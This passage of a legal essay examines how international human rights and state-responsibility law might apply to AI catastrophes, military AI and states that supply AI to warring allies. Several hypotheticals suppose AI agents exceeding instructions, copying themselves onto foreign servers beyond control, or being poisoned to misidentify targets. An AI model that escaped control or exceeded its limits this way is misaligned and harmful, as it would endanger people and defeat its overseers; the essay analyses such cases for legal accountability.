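A respondent state would rely heavily on *Osman*, because extinction threatens nobody in particular and nobody can say when it might happen. The dangerous-activities cases are the natural reply, because the people beside the Istanbul tip were not individually identified and the explosion came two years after the warning. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, a 2024 climate case brought by older Swiss women, the European Court also explained that an "immediate" risk can mean a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable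 threat that is reasonably close to the person and in time. The threat from an AI system that had failed its safety tests might meet that description, but a threat forecast from systems that nobody has built probably would not.

The Human Rights Committee's record is mixed. Druzin and colleagues cite *Billy v. Australia* (2022), in which the Committee considered threats to Torres Strait Islanders from sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead. The islanders won on other rights but lost on the right to life, because the majority thought Australia still had time to protect or relocate them. The best answer to that reasoning is that an AI catastrophe might leave no time to adapt and nowhere to move people to.

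Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. In 1984 the Committee called them one of the greatest threats to the right to life, in a comment reproduced in *General Comments and Recommendations*. The 2018 comment says that threatening or using them is incompatible with respect for that right. Yet in 1993 the Committee rejected a complaint by thousands of Dutch citizens about plans to station nuclear cruise missiles in their country, because the plans neither violated their right to life nor created an imminent prospect of a violation. The Committee seems willing to condemn a danger to everyone in general terms but reluctant to treat any one person as a victim of that danger. This reluctance makes the duty much harder to enforce, though it does not disprove that the duty exists.

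### Unknown odds and the choice of measures

Critics also object that nobody knows the probability of extinction, while the benefits of AI are fairly certain. John McGinnis, an American law professor, argues that regulation aimed at this risk should wait until regulators know more. In reply, Druzin and colleagues cite Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle. Sunstein accepts precaution, and favours a large margin of safety, when people cannot assign a probability to a possible catastrophe.

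The precautionary principle deals better with the unknown probability of extinction than with the benefits lost by restricting AI. If AI can find new medicines, a ban would also lead to deaths, and the right to life protects those patients too. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration helps here because it calls for cost-effective measures. Safety tests, incident reports and a working means of shutdown would delay few medicines, so a state would struggle to explain why it required none of them. The case for a long moratorium is much weaker, because a court would have to weigh the deaths a moratorium might cause against deaths from AI that nobody can estimate.

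Courts also defer to governments on which measures to take, and the European Court calls this latitude the margin of appreciation. A government could invoke it to defend choosing voluntary standards over licences, but the margin has limits. In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the court left the choice of defences against mudslides to the authorities, yet found a breach because they had neither repaired a damaged dam nor warned the town below it. In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, it allowed states wide discretion over how to cut emissions but much less over whether to set adequate targets.

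By the same reasoning, a state that hosts leading AI companies and has no safety rules for them would be the most exposed to a claim. EU member states would have a better defence, because the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its preamble mentions problems of control, though Druzin and colleagues say that the act does not directly confront extinction. A claimant would have to show that these rules were plainly inadequate, and judges rarely second-guess technical regulation in that much detail.

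### People outside the state's territory

Human rights treaties protect people within a state's jurisdiction, which usually means people on its territory. This limit matters less for extinction than for smaller catastrophes. An AI system that could kill everyone would also kill the residents of the state that runs it, who could demand safeguards that would also protect foreigners. The limit becomes serious when all the likely victims are abroad, as with the AI-controlled dam just upstream of a border.

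Under the traditional tests, a state owes human rights duties to people abroad if it controls the territory they are in, as in a military occupation, or has power over them personally, as in detention. Neither test would cover the villagers below the dam.

The Human Rights Committee applies a wider test, which covers everyone over whose enjoyment of the right to life the state has power or effective control. This includes people abroad whom the state's activities affect in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". *UN Human Rights Committee Clarifies, Expands Guidance on Right to Life* (Northeastern University School of Law, 2018) notes that this arguably expands the usual test, which requires control over the person. The Committee also expects states to regulate companies on their territory whose activities have such effects abroad. A flood from the dam would easily meet the Committee's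 test. If an AI agent copied itself through several countries before it killed anyone, a respondent state could argue that the effect was foreseeable but not direct.

The Inter-American Court looks at who controls the source of the harm. It said in its 2017 opinion that a state can be responsible for significant damage to people abroad if the activity that caused it originated on the state's territory or under its effective control. Druzin and colleagues apply this to AI without reservation. The opinion concerned environmental damage, so a respondent would at least contest extending it to AI.

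The European Court takes a narrower view of jurisdiction. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of 32 other countries, and the court held that they were not within those countries' jurisdiction. The court would probably reach the same conclusion about people harmed abroad by an accident with a civilian AI system. Military attacks may be different, because in 2025 the court held that Russia had jurisdiction over people it attacked in parts of Ukraine that it did not control. The United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, has long maintained that the Covenant does not apply outside its territory.

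Future generations have even less protection. Extinction would prevent countless people from being born, and many philosophers consider this the greater part of the loss. The Committee mentions future generations' right to life when it discusses the environment, but a person who never exists cannot bring a complaint and, on the ordinary reading, cannot be deprived of life. Human rights law would therefore count only the deaths of people alive at the time, though these are surely grave enough to justify any reasonable precaution.

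### The Council of Europe's AI convention

A newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, expressly applies human rights to AI. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can also join. It requires each party to adopt or maintain measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These measures must reflect the severity and probability of the harm and, where appropriate, include tests before a system's first use and after significant changes.

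Parties must also provide remedies for human rights violations and set up independent oversight. They must consider a moratorium or ban only for uses of AI that they themselves judge incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention does not mention extinction. Its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) says that the convention is not intended to create new human rights obligations, so it would mainly make existing duties more concrete.

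Each party must address the risks from private companies' AI activities, but can either apply the convention's principles to the companies or take other appropriate measures, which may be voluntary. Norway has chosen to apply the principles, and Ukraine to take other measures. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises the lack of clarity, given how much AI development private companies do.

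The convention's exclusions matter more to a claim about a state's own AI. The convention does not cover national defence, so it would not apply to a military targeting system. Parties also do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law as saying that the convention's breadth and caveats raise serious doubts about enforcement. The EU's AI Act, which is to be the main law implementing the convention in the EU, also excludes systems used exclusively for national security, according to EU Monitor.

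A third exclusion covers research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. A claimant could argue that releasing an experimental agent on the open internet counts as such testing. None of the exclusions removes a state's other duties, including those of its defence ministry under the Covenant, because Article 21 preserves existing human rights obligations.

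The convention was not yet in force in late October 2026. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record, lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) explains that entry into force requires five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so at least three of the next four ratifications would have to come from member states.

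Until then, signatories must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. This obligation is weak, and a government that merely postponed its AI safety laws would be unlikely to breach it.

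## When an AI system's conduct counts as the state's own

A claimant that has identified a duty must next show that the conduct that breached it counts as the state's own, because a state is not responsible for everything its citizens and companies do. The Articles on State Responsibility list the circumstances in which conduct is attributed to a state. Under the International Law Commission's commentary, conduct outside the list is not the state's unless the state has specially agreed to answer for it. The list covers only the conduct of people and groups of people, so an adviser would begin with whoever ordered, ran or supervised the AI system.

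### Officials and private bodies with public powers

Article 4 makes the conduct of every state organ an act of the state. An organ can be a ministry, a court, an army or a junior police officer, and it can belong to the central government or to a province. In the Myanmar case, according to Human Rights Watch, the judges found that state organs other than the security forces had also committed acts of genocide. If a city's police run armed drones, the state is responsible for how they are used, even if its constitution gives the central government no power over local policing.

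A government cannot avoid this rule by leaving a body off its organisation chart. In the 2007 Srebrenica judgment, the ICJ held that a group counts as an organ if it is completely dependent on the state and is ultimately only the state's instrument. This test is very hard to meet. The Bosnian Serb leaders relied on Belgrade, but they had some real independence and differed with it over strategy, so the court did not treat their forces as an organ of Serbia. An AI company with many customers would clearly fail the test, however much the army buys from it. A company might pass if an intelligence service had created, staffed and funded it and dictated its every decision.

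Article 5 covers bodies that are not state organs but exercise public powers that the law gives them. The Commission's examples include private prison guards and airlines that carry out immigration checks. A railway company with police powers acts for the state when its guards make an arrest, but not when it sells a ticket. Likewise, if a statute lets a company decide whom to detain at the border, and the company uses its own software to decide, those decisions are the state's. A claimant need not prove that an official controlled them. The company does not act for the state when it sells the same software to a supermarket.

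### Officials who exceed their orders

Under Article 7, the conduct of a state organ, or of a body with public powers, remains the state's even if the organ or body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. In the leading case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a Frenchman named Caire, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. A claims commission held Mexico responsible in 1929 because the officers had acted under cover of their rank and used the means that came with it. Mexico would have been responsible even if their superiors had countermanded an order.

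The Spanish government justified this rule in 1898 on the practical ground that a victim can rarely prove whether an official acted on orders. Proving this would be even harder for victims of an AI system, since the state normally holds the instructions, settings and logs. Under the rule, a lieutenant who switches off the approval step in a decision-support system against orders still acts for the state. The only exception is purely private conduct, such as an off-duty officer flying a home-built drone at a neighbour after a quarrel.

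### Private groups, control and later approval

Article 8 applies to private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the conduct that broke the law. The ICJ applied this idea strictly in its 1986 ruling on Nicaragua's case against the United States over the contras, rebels whom Washington had financed and supplied. The court held the United States responsible for its own support of the rebels. For the United States to be responsible for their atrocities too, Nicaragua had to prove that Washington had "effective control" of the operations in which they took place, and the rebels' general dependence on American help did not prove that.

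In *Tadić* (1999), the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by helping to plan and supervise an armed group's operations as well as paying for them. The case was one man's criminal trial, and the judges had to decide which rules of war applied. In 2007, the ICJ refused to use the overall control test for state responsibility and required effective control over each operation in which the violations occurred.

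Zigane argues in *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?* that overall control would suit AI better than effective control, because algorithms are opaque and human control over them is weakening. A claimant would therefore find it extremely difficult to prove that a state directed an armed group's violations. The difficulty is real, but the model's opacity is probably not the main cause. The claimant has to prove the state's relationship with the group, and software may provide a better record of that than a telephone call would. If a state's officers hold the passwords, choose the targets and approve each mission, their logins are good evidence of effective control. If the state handed over a trained model and the group picks its own targets, the state lacks effective control, and the claim would have to rest on the separate rules about supplying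 and supporting others.

Under Article 11, private conduct also becomes the state's own if the state later acknowledges and adopts it. In the Tehran hostages case, militants seized the American embassy on their own initiative. Ayatollah Khomeini then announced that the occupation would continue in order to pressure the United States, and the court held that this decision made the occupation an act of Iran.

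A state does not make conduct its own merely by praising it. If hackers release an AI agent that shuts down a neighbouring country's power grid, and their government congratulates them, the attack is still the hackers' own. If the government then decides to keep the agent running until the neighbour makes concessions, it has adopted the attack, at least from that point on. Clear adoption can also settle whether a state is responsible when it is unclear who gave the orders. When Israelis captured the Nazi official Adolf Eichmann in Argentina in 1960, Israel's foreign minister called them a "volunteer group". The International Law Commission thinks that Israel's later conduct may have made the capture its own, whoever had sent them.

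### A tool, an agent or a gap in the law

If an AI system takes the last step before the harm, the simplest way to decide whether the state acted is to treat the system as its tool. When a state launches a missile, the launch is the state's act, and nobody looks for separate conduct by the missile. Governments have mostly spoken of AI in the same way. According to Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), a 2024 summit on military AI concluded that responsibility can never pass to machines.

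Boutin agrees that attribution needs human conduct, but argues that the people who matter change as a system becomes more autonomous.

| How the system works | Example | Conduct that Boutin would rely on |
|---|---|---|
| An operator directly controls it | Object recognition used as a visual aid | The operator's |
| It runs alone once activated | Air defence in automatic mode | That of the people who decided to deploy it and set its limits |
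| An operator approves its proposals | Software that suggests targets | The operator's, or that of the people who adopted the system, depending on how much control the operator really had |
| It evolves beyond human control | None yet | Possibly no human's, in which case the system might count as an agent of the state |

In the third row, Boutin doubts that an operator who cannot influence the outcome has engaged in any relevant conduct. This seems to concede too much, because an officer who approves a strike after two seconds has still approved it. The officer and the general who adopted the software are also organs of the same state, so for attribution it does not matter which of them the claimant names. It would matter if they served different states, or if the operator worked for a contractor.

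Boutin also argues that attribution depends on a causal link between someone's conduct and the breach. Gupta calls this a fundamental error. The commentary supports Gupta, since it bases attribution on legal criteria and not merely on factual causation. What an officer does on duty is the state's act, whatever it leads to. But causation matters when the claimant tries to prove the breach. If an officer only switched on a system, the claimant must connect that act to the deaths before a court can call it an unlawful killing.

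Gupta's other criticism is less fair. He reads Boutin as absolving the state once a system becomes fully autonomous. Boutin does say that the link to any human might then be too weak, but also suggests that the system itself could be an agent acting on the state's instructions or under its control, within Article 8. Boutin dislikes this solution because it encourages people to attribute moral agency or legal personality to machines, and prefers an account that still includes humans.

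The solution also has a technical weakness, because a system beyond human control is hard to fit under a rule based on control. A claimant would have to rely on the instructions that somebody once gave it. Boutin suggests that Article 7 might help if the system disobeyed those instructions. Under the commentary, however, Article 7 applies only to organs and bodies with public powers, not to private agents under Article 8. For private agents, attribution depends on whether the unauthorised act was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it.

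*Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (Pacholska 2022) proposes a version of the agent theory that avoids this problem. It would treat fully autonomous weapons, meaning ones that can change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework, much like state organs under Article 4. Article 7 would then apply to them, and the state would be responsible for a weapon that disobeyed orders, just as Mexico was responsible for its two officers. The proposal is partly meant to be fairer to commanders. If the state's responsibility depends on a commander's wrongful decision, the commander may face a disciplinary or criminal charge when a complex machine that passed its legal review malfunctions.

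Pacholska explicitly proposes that the law should come to treat AI systems as agents of the state. She borrows the ICJ's 1949 definition of a United Nations agent as "any person through whom it acts", and argues that nothing in the definition excludes objects. The word "person" is an obvious difficulty. Gupta objects that supporters of the theory show only that nothing forbids it and have not found a basis for it in the law of responsibility. The theory also raises a problem in war, because whether an attack on civilians breaks the rule of distinction may depend on what the attacker reasonably believed, and it is unclear how a court would apply that test to an automated weapon.

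Other writers think existing law may have gaps. According to Gupta, Jaemin Lee considers the matter unsettled until lawyers decide what kind of thing AI is, because a system might one day operate beyond its owner's knowledge and control. Lee suggests that a state could delegate authority to an AI system, which would then count as an organ or entity. Pacholska notes that international law has no general rule making states answer for their objects, only special regimes such as the one for objects launched into space.

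The tool theory seems sufficient for every system that exists today, and it is the safest basis for a claim because it requires no change in the law. Someone in the government chose to use the system, or allowed others to use it, and that choice is an act of the state. In most cases where victims might recover nothing, the state acted carefully and broke no duty. A new rule of attribution would not help these victims much, because they would still have to prove a breach. They would need a rule of liability without fault, which Boutin thinks states should debate for military AI.

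### Output that nobody chose

Pacholska illustrates the difference between attribution and breach with an imaginary army base near a front line. Villagers fleeing an attack approach the base after dark, carrying machetes for protection, and do not respond to warnings. The base's defence system flags them as a threat. In one version, human sentries confirm the threat and the commander orders the system to fire. In the other, the system fires without human approval.

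In both versions, the commander's conduct counts as the state's own because the commander is a state organ. Pacholska argues that in the first version the state did not break the rule of distinction, because the commander made an honest and reasonable mistake after taking every feasible precaution. Other scholars dispute this reading and think that mistakes do not excuse a breach. In the second version, the state is responsible because the commander fielded a system that attacked people without the available checks. Nobody chose to kill villagers in either version, and the state's responsibility depends on how carefully people acted beforehand.

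The same reasoning applies on a larger scale. Suppose a ministry tells an AI agent to stop a cyberattack by any effective means, and the agent disables a foreign telephone network that the attackers are using. Thousands of people die because they cannot call an ambulance. The ministry cannot disown the agent's choice, because giving the agent that goal and that access was the ministry's own act. The claimant then has to show which duty this breached, most likely the no-harm rule.

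If the ministry had instructed the agent to leave telephone networks alone, the tool theory would treat its failure to follow the instruction as a malfunction. Attribution would not depend on Article 7, since the officials who launched the agent would still have acted for the state. The instruction matters mainly to whether the state breached its duty. It is evidence of care if the ministry had tested whether the agent stayed within such limits, but very weak evidence if earlier versions had regularly exceeded them.

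### Contractors, thieves and lost contact

Many governments will pay a company to run a model for them, and the company's staff may be the only people who operate it. Officials who act on the model's output still act for the state. If the company itself acts on the output, attribution depends on the company's role. A firm with legal authority to run an air defence system exercises public power, so under Articles 5 and 7 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a launch would count as the state's conduct even if it broke the firm's own rules.

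Without such authority, the claimant must prove that the state instructed, directed or controlled the conduct. Suppose a ministry hires a company to map an enemy's computer networks, and the company's AI agent wrecks a hospital's systems while probing them. A court might well consider that damage incidental to the mission and attribute it to the state. It would be less likely to do so if the company used the same access to blackmail a bank. The Commission treats even a state-owned company as separate from the state unless the company exercises public powers or the state uses its ownership to achieve the particular result.

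When outsiders steal a state's AI model, they are responsible for what they do with it. If a criminal gang copies a military planning model and uses it to attack a dam, the attack is attributed to the gang, and if another state's intelligence service does so, it is attributed to that other state. The state that built the model is responsible only for its own conduct, such as leaving the files on a badly protected server or failing to tell anyone about the theft.

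If an enemy tampers with an AI system and the state keeps running it, the state's use of the system is still its own conduct. For example, an enemy might corrupt the training data so that an army's targeting program mistakes ambulances for missile launchers. The deception may help to show that the army took reasonable care, but it doesn't change whose conduct it was. If intruders take over a drone completely and fly it into a crowd, however, the flight is their act. The boundary could be hard to draw for an agent that usually obeys its operators but occasionally obeys an intruder.

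A state's decision to deploy autonomous drones is still its act if it later loses contact with them, for example because of jamming. Sea mines raise the same problem. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a neutral state that laid mines off its coast had to give notice of them. The International Law Commission uses this rule to show that an action (laying the mines) and an omission (failing to give notice) can together make a state responsible.

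An AI agent that copies itself onto foreign servers could outlast the ministry that launched it, and perhaps the government too. A change of government does not end the state's responsibility, because the state remains the same legal person. On a strict version of the agent theory, however, control would end when contact was lost, so a state might benefit from losing control of its own weapons. This is another reason to prefer the tool theory, under which responsibility depends on what officials did while they still had a choice. Officials also continue to act, or fail to act, after contact is lost. They may be able to warn the countries in danger, ask hosting companies to shut servers down or publish what they know about how to stop the agent.

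### From act to omission

If the claimant cannot attribute the harmful act to the state, it can often still bring a case over the state's failure to act. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed Enrico Tellini, an Italian general leading an international border commission. Jurists appointed by the League of Nations advised that a state is responsible for a political crime against foreigners on its territory only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent the crime and bring the criminals to justice. A failure by the Greek police to take those measures would therefore have counted as an act of Greece, even though the killing itself did not.

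The ordinary rules on attribution also cover a state's failure to act. Regulators, police forces and export offices are all organs under Article 4, so their inaction is the state's own. In the Myanmar case, as Akin recounts, the state answered on this basis for genocide by civilians who acted alongside its forces. The claimant in an AI case would have to prove that the state had a duty to prevent the harm, that officials had the knowledge of the danger which that duty requires, and that they failed to use a lawful means of reducing it, such as revoking a licence or disconnecting a server. It would not have to establish who operated the system or whether the system was a tool or an agent.

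Suppose a private company's AI agent begins to attack hospitals abroad, and the company reports this to its government's cybersecurity office. The agent's attacks are not the government's conduct. But if the office has the power to order a shutdown and leaves the report unread over a long weekend, its delay counts as the government's conduct. The claimant has to prove when the report arrived and what the office could have done, but not that anyone in government wanted the attacks or had any connection with the company.

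The change may reduce what a court orders the state to pay, because the state now answers for its own failure and not for the killings themselves. Gupta, on Verfassungsblog, points out that a state could also plead that it did its best or that nobody could have foreseen what an opaque system would do, but thinks the state would at least have to show that it had regulated such systems. Boutin considers that a state must seek information from its suppliers and test what it acquires, so ignorance would be a weaker defence for a state that bought the system itself.

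## When a state supplies or backs someone else's AI

A state can contribute to mass killing without running any AI itself. It might sell a targeting program to an ally at war, share satellite data or computing power, fund the company that wrote the program, or let that company export it. If the ally's officers choose the targets, the strikes are the ally's acts, and the supplier is responsible only for its own help. Boutin calls this derived responsibility. The rules on such help differ mainly in what the supplier must know and whether anyone must already have broken the law.

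### Aid or assistance under Article 16

Under Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for aiding or assisting another state's wrongful act if it knows the circumstances of the act and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper committed it. The ICJ accepted in 2007 that this rule is customary law. Attacks on civilians easily meet the second condition because the law forbids every state to commit them, but the condition could matter for weapons reviews. The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, so it could help an ally skip the review the protocol requires and not be responsible under Article 16, unless customary law requires reviews too.

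Knowledge is harder to prove. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, a state that gives aid does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it, and it is not responsible if it was unaware of the intended use. It is therefore not enough that the supplier should have known of that use. General-purpose AI makes knowledge especially difficult to prove, because an army may use one language model to translate documents, schedule lorries and rank targets. A government that lends the army computing power might see only how many processors are busy. It could know that its ally bombs homes unlawfully without knowing that its own help contributed.

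Usage data could fill that gap if the supplier runs the model on its own servers. If, after the first reports of massacres, officials arrange not to receive the data, a court could well treat their deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

It is unclear whether the supplier must also intend to help with the wrongful act. Article 16 mentions only knowledge, but the commentary adds that the supplier must have meant its aid to facilitate the wrongful conduct. If intent means purpose, nearly every supplier would escape responsibility, since governments usually arm allies to help them win or to earn money. On a more workable reading, a state intends a result if it gives help while virtually certain that the help will bring the result about. The ICJ has not chosen between these readings, so a claimant should try to prove near-certainty and also look for evidence of purpose.

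The aid does not have to be essential, but under the commentary it must contribute significantly to the wrongful act. A claimant would certainly quote another passage of the commentary, which seems to accept that aid may contribute only to a minor degree. For a targeting program, the best evidence would be logs that link its output to particular strikes. Without them, a claimant might rely on the pace of the campaign. If an army hit 50 targets a day before it received the program and 500 a day afterwards, with the same number of analysts, the program's contribution would be hard to deny. A model that only tidied up the army's weekly reports would contribute very little.

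A state can also help by providing a place to operate from. In 1986 American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Libya, which accused the United Kingdom of contributing directly to the raid. The British government replied that the raid was lawful self-defence. A government that lets an ally run a destructive cyberattack from its data centres would be open to a similar accusation.

Article 16 has two further limits. It applies only once the other state has committed the wrongful act, so it cannot support a complaint about a risky sale before anyone is hurt. It also covers only help to another state. If a government gives targeting software to a rebel group, other rules apply. In the contras case, for example, the United States breached the ban on intervention by arming and training the rebels.

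### Rules that require less, or cover other recipients

The other rules on support compare with Article 16 roughly as follows.

| Rule | What the supplier must know | Must the violation have happened? | Does it cover software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | The circumstances of the wrongful act, and perhaps an intent to help | Yes | Yes |
| Complicity in genocide | That the perpetrator aims to destroy a protected group | Yes | Yes |
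| Common Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions | A foreseeable risk of violations | No | Yes |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 6 | That the arms would be used for listed crimes | No | Only with listed arms, munitions or parts |
| Arms Trade Treaty, Article 7 | An overriding risk of serious violations | No | Same as Article 6 |
| Article 41 | Notice of a serious breach, which the Commission assumes | Yes | Yes |

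Article III of the Genocide Convention forbids complicity in genocide. In the Srebrenica case, the ICJ borrowed much of its test for complicity from Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility, which covers only aid to another state. But the court applied the test to help for the Bosnian Serb forces, who were not an organ of any recognised state, so the Convention covers some cases that Article 16 does not. The court held that an accomplice must at least know of the perpetrator's specific intent, but did not decide whether it must share that intent.

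A supplier could therefore know that its program was helping to kill thousands of civilians and still not be an accomplice to genocide, if it believed that the army was merely indifferent to their deaths. The judges in the Myanmar case split nine to six over intent, despite having years of evidence. A supplier would argue that it could not have been sure of an intent that six judges did not accept. Sudan accused the United Arab Emirates of complicity for backing a militia in Darfur, but the ICJ removed the case from its list in 2025 for lack of jurisdiction.

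*The duty to ensure respect.* Common Article 1, which is identical in all four Geneva Conventions of 1949, obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions in all circumstances. *Military AI and Common Article 1* (Roscini, 2026) derives from it a duty not to transfer AI systems, technical expertise, operational data or intelligence where there is a foreseeable risk that the recipient will use them unlawfully. The supplier must assess that risk before the transfer. States must also use whatever lawful influence they have to stop ongoing violations. Roscini treats these as due diligence duties, so a supplier that took every reasonable measure is not in breach because the recipient broke a promise.

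This is probably the best rule for a claimant, because it covers any kind of support and does not require proof that the supplier knew of a particular attack. But states disagree about whether it applies to wars in which they are not fighting. Roscini notes that the ICRC, the ICJ and several states think it does. Others, including the United States, reject that reading, and the US position matters because so much military AI comes from there.

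More than 110 states have joined the 2013 Arms Trade Treaty, including Germany, the United Kingdom and China, but not the United States or Russia. Under Article 6, a party must not authorise a transfer if it knows at the time that the arms would be used for genocide, crimes against humanity, attacks directed at civilians or certain other war crimes. If Article 6 does not prohibit an export, Article 7 requires the exporting state to assess whether the arms could be used to commit or facilitate serious violations of the law of armed conflict or of human rights law. The state must consider measures to reduce the risk and refuse the licence if an "overriding" risk remains. If it learns something new after granting the licence, the treaty only encourages it to reassess.

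The treaty lists eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, and extends both articles to ammunition and to parts supplied in a form that allows assembly of the listed arms. It does not mention software. It would presumably cover a targeting model inside an armed drone as part of the drone, but a model that an army downloads and runs on ordinary computers falls into no category. A claimant could argue that such a model is a part of the missile system it directs, but the model supplies target coordinates, which are not used to assemble a missile.

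Parties may apply the treaty more widely, and many states control more than it requires. The EU's common rules on arms exports apply to a military list that includes specially designed military software, such as programs for command and intelligence. Member states must refuse a licence where there is a clear risk that the recipient might use the item for serious violations of the law of armed conflict. The remaining gap is general-purpose models, which an army can buy with a credit card and which fall outside the list because they were not designed for military use.

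*Serious breaches.* Article 41 of the Articles on State Responsibility concerns gross or systematic violations of peremptory norms, the few rules that no treaty can set aside. These norms include the prohibitions of genocide, crimes against humanity and aggression, and the basic rules of armed conflict. Other states must not recognise as lawful a situation created by such a breach or help to maintain it, and they must co-operate to end the breach by lawful means. In 2001 the Commission was unsure whether the duty to co-operate was already law.

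Article 41 is most useful against a lasting situation. In July 2024 the ICJ advised all states not to help maintain the situation created by Israel's unlawful presence in the occupied Palestinian territory. By the same reasoning, a state should not supply a face-recognition network that an army uses to control movement in an unlawfully annexed province. A single massacre by an autonomous weapon leaves less of a situation to maintain, so Article 41 would add little to the other rules in that case.

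### Nicaragua v. Germany

Most of these rules are at issue in a case that Nicaragua brought at the ICJ on 1 March 2024 over German support for Israel's war in Gaza. Nicaragua asked for an urgent order that Germany suspend its military aid. On 30 April the judges refused by fifteen votes to one, according to the ICJ's *Summary of the Order of 30 April 2024* (2024). They gave little reasoning but set out Germany's account of its exports at length.

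Germany told the court that its ministries check every licence for a clear risk of genocide, crimes against humanity or grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. The value of its licences had fallen from about €200 million in October 2023 to about €1 million in March 2024, and 98 per cent of those granted since 7 October 2023 were for "other military equipment" rather than "war weapons". The 98 per cent figure would be less reassuring in a case about AI, because targeting software would presumably count as other military equipment even though it could contribute to more deaths than a crate of rifles.

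The judges reminded all states of their duties when transferring arms to parties to an armed conflict, and stated that every state bound by the Geneva Conventions must ensure respect for them, whether or not it is fighting. They also refused Germany's request to strike out the case. Judge Cleveland wrote separately that states must proactively find out whether the weapons they transfer might be used for violations. Judge Al-Khasawneh dissented, pointing to a licence for 3,000 portable anti-tank weapons for use against an enemy that had no tanks.

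The order did not decide whether Germany had broken the law. Nicaragua filed its full argument in July 2025. Three months later, on the last permitted day, Germany objected to the court's jurisdiction, and the objection suspended the rest of the case (Talmon 2025, *Nicaragua v. Germany*). At hearings from 7 to 10 September 2026, Germany argued that the two countries had no legal dispute when Nicaragua sued. Its lawyers complained that the formal notice was sent from a Yahoo address to a general inbox, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Germany urges International Court of Justice to throw out Nicaragua genocide case*. They also argued that the court could not judge Germany without first judging Israel, which is not a party.

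Law for Palestine's *Nicaragua v. Germany before the ICJ* (2026), an advocacy group's guide, lists the further objection that Germany accepts the court's jurisdiction only over disputes about situations or facts after 2008. N1 reported that the case was still pending in late November. According to Reuters' *Nicaragua maintains German arms exports to Israel violate international law*, a ruling on jurisdiction was expected before the end of 2026, but Talmon forecast one in the first half of 2027 and a final judgment in about 2030.

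The facts have changed since the order. From 8 August to 23 November 2025, Germany stopped approving exports of weapons that Israel could use in Gaza. After it lifted the restrictions, manufacturers received licences worth €800 million for the first half of 2026, according to a Der Spiegel report cited in Yeni Şafak's *Germany challenges ICJ jurisdiction in Nicaragua genocide case*. Just Security argues that the sharp reduction in exports Germany described to the court no longer holds. The total does not show whether Israel could use the equipment in Gaza, since one submarine could account for much of it. Germany also maintains that it has authorised no war weapons for Israel since 2024. Still, the court refused the first request partly because exports had collapsed, so it might view a second one differently.

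The order suggests that a careful licensing system gives AI suppliers a good defence against an urgent order, and perhaps against the claim itself. That defence depends on the quality of the checks. An export office that assessed a program once and never looked at later versions would have trouble showing that it had assessed the version its ally was using.

### National courts and the F-35

National courts have moved faster, because they can review their own government's licences. In February 2024 the Hague Court of Appeal ordered the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 fighter parts to Israel, finding a clear risk that Israel would use the aircraft in serious violations of the law of armed conflict. The Dutch government had relied on an open-ended licence from 2016, and the court held that it should have reassessed the licence when the war began. Judge Cleveland contrasted those facts with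 the evidence about Germany. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court ruled that the minister, not the courts, should assess the risk. It gave the government six weeks to reassess the licence and left the ban in place meanwhile.

British judges deferred more to the government. It had suspended about 30 export licences in September 2024 because of a clear risk of serious violations in Gaza, but it kept supplying parts to the international F-35 pool, from which Israel also draws. Al-Haq, a Palestinian human rights group, challenged that exception. In June 2025 the High Court dismissed the claim, treating the decision as a political one for ministers who answer to Parliament.

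The F-35 pool, like a general-purpose model on a shared cloud, serves many customers at once, so the supplier can argue that cutting off one would damage the rest. The argument is weaker for AI, because a provider can usually close one account without affecting the others. If the Dutch approach spreads, the most exposed governments will be those that issued a broad software licence in peacetime and did not reassess it once the customer was at war.

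### Four kinds of support

When a state transfers an AI system, Common Article 1 applies to the decision, and the Arms Trade Treaty also applies if the system comes with a listed weapon. Article 16 becomes relevant once the recipient uses the system to break the law. The same rules apply whether the state sells the system or gives it away, even to an ally.

The Arms Trade Treaty does not cover sharing data or computing power, but Article 16 and common Article 1 do. Live drone video for a particular strike is the clearest case of significant help, since the supplier can see the target. Server time, like electricity, has many uses, so the claimant would have to show that the supplier knew what it was being used for.

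A research grant to a start-up that sells to a foreign army five years later is too remote to count as assistance under Article 16, which in any case covers only aid to another state. A grant to adapt a model for that army's current campaign is much closer to direct military aid.

A state that only hosts a company whose product is used abroad gives no help of its own, so a claim against it would rest on its failure to regulate the company. Common Article 1 applies if there is an armed conflict, and the duty to prevent genocide applies if there is a serious risk of it.

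### Private AI companies in a war

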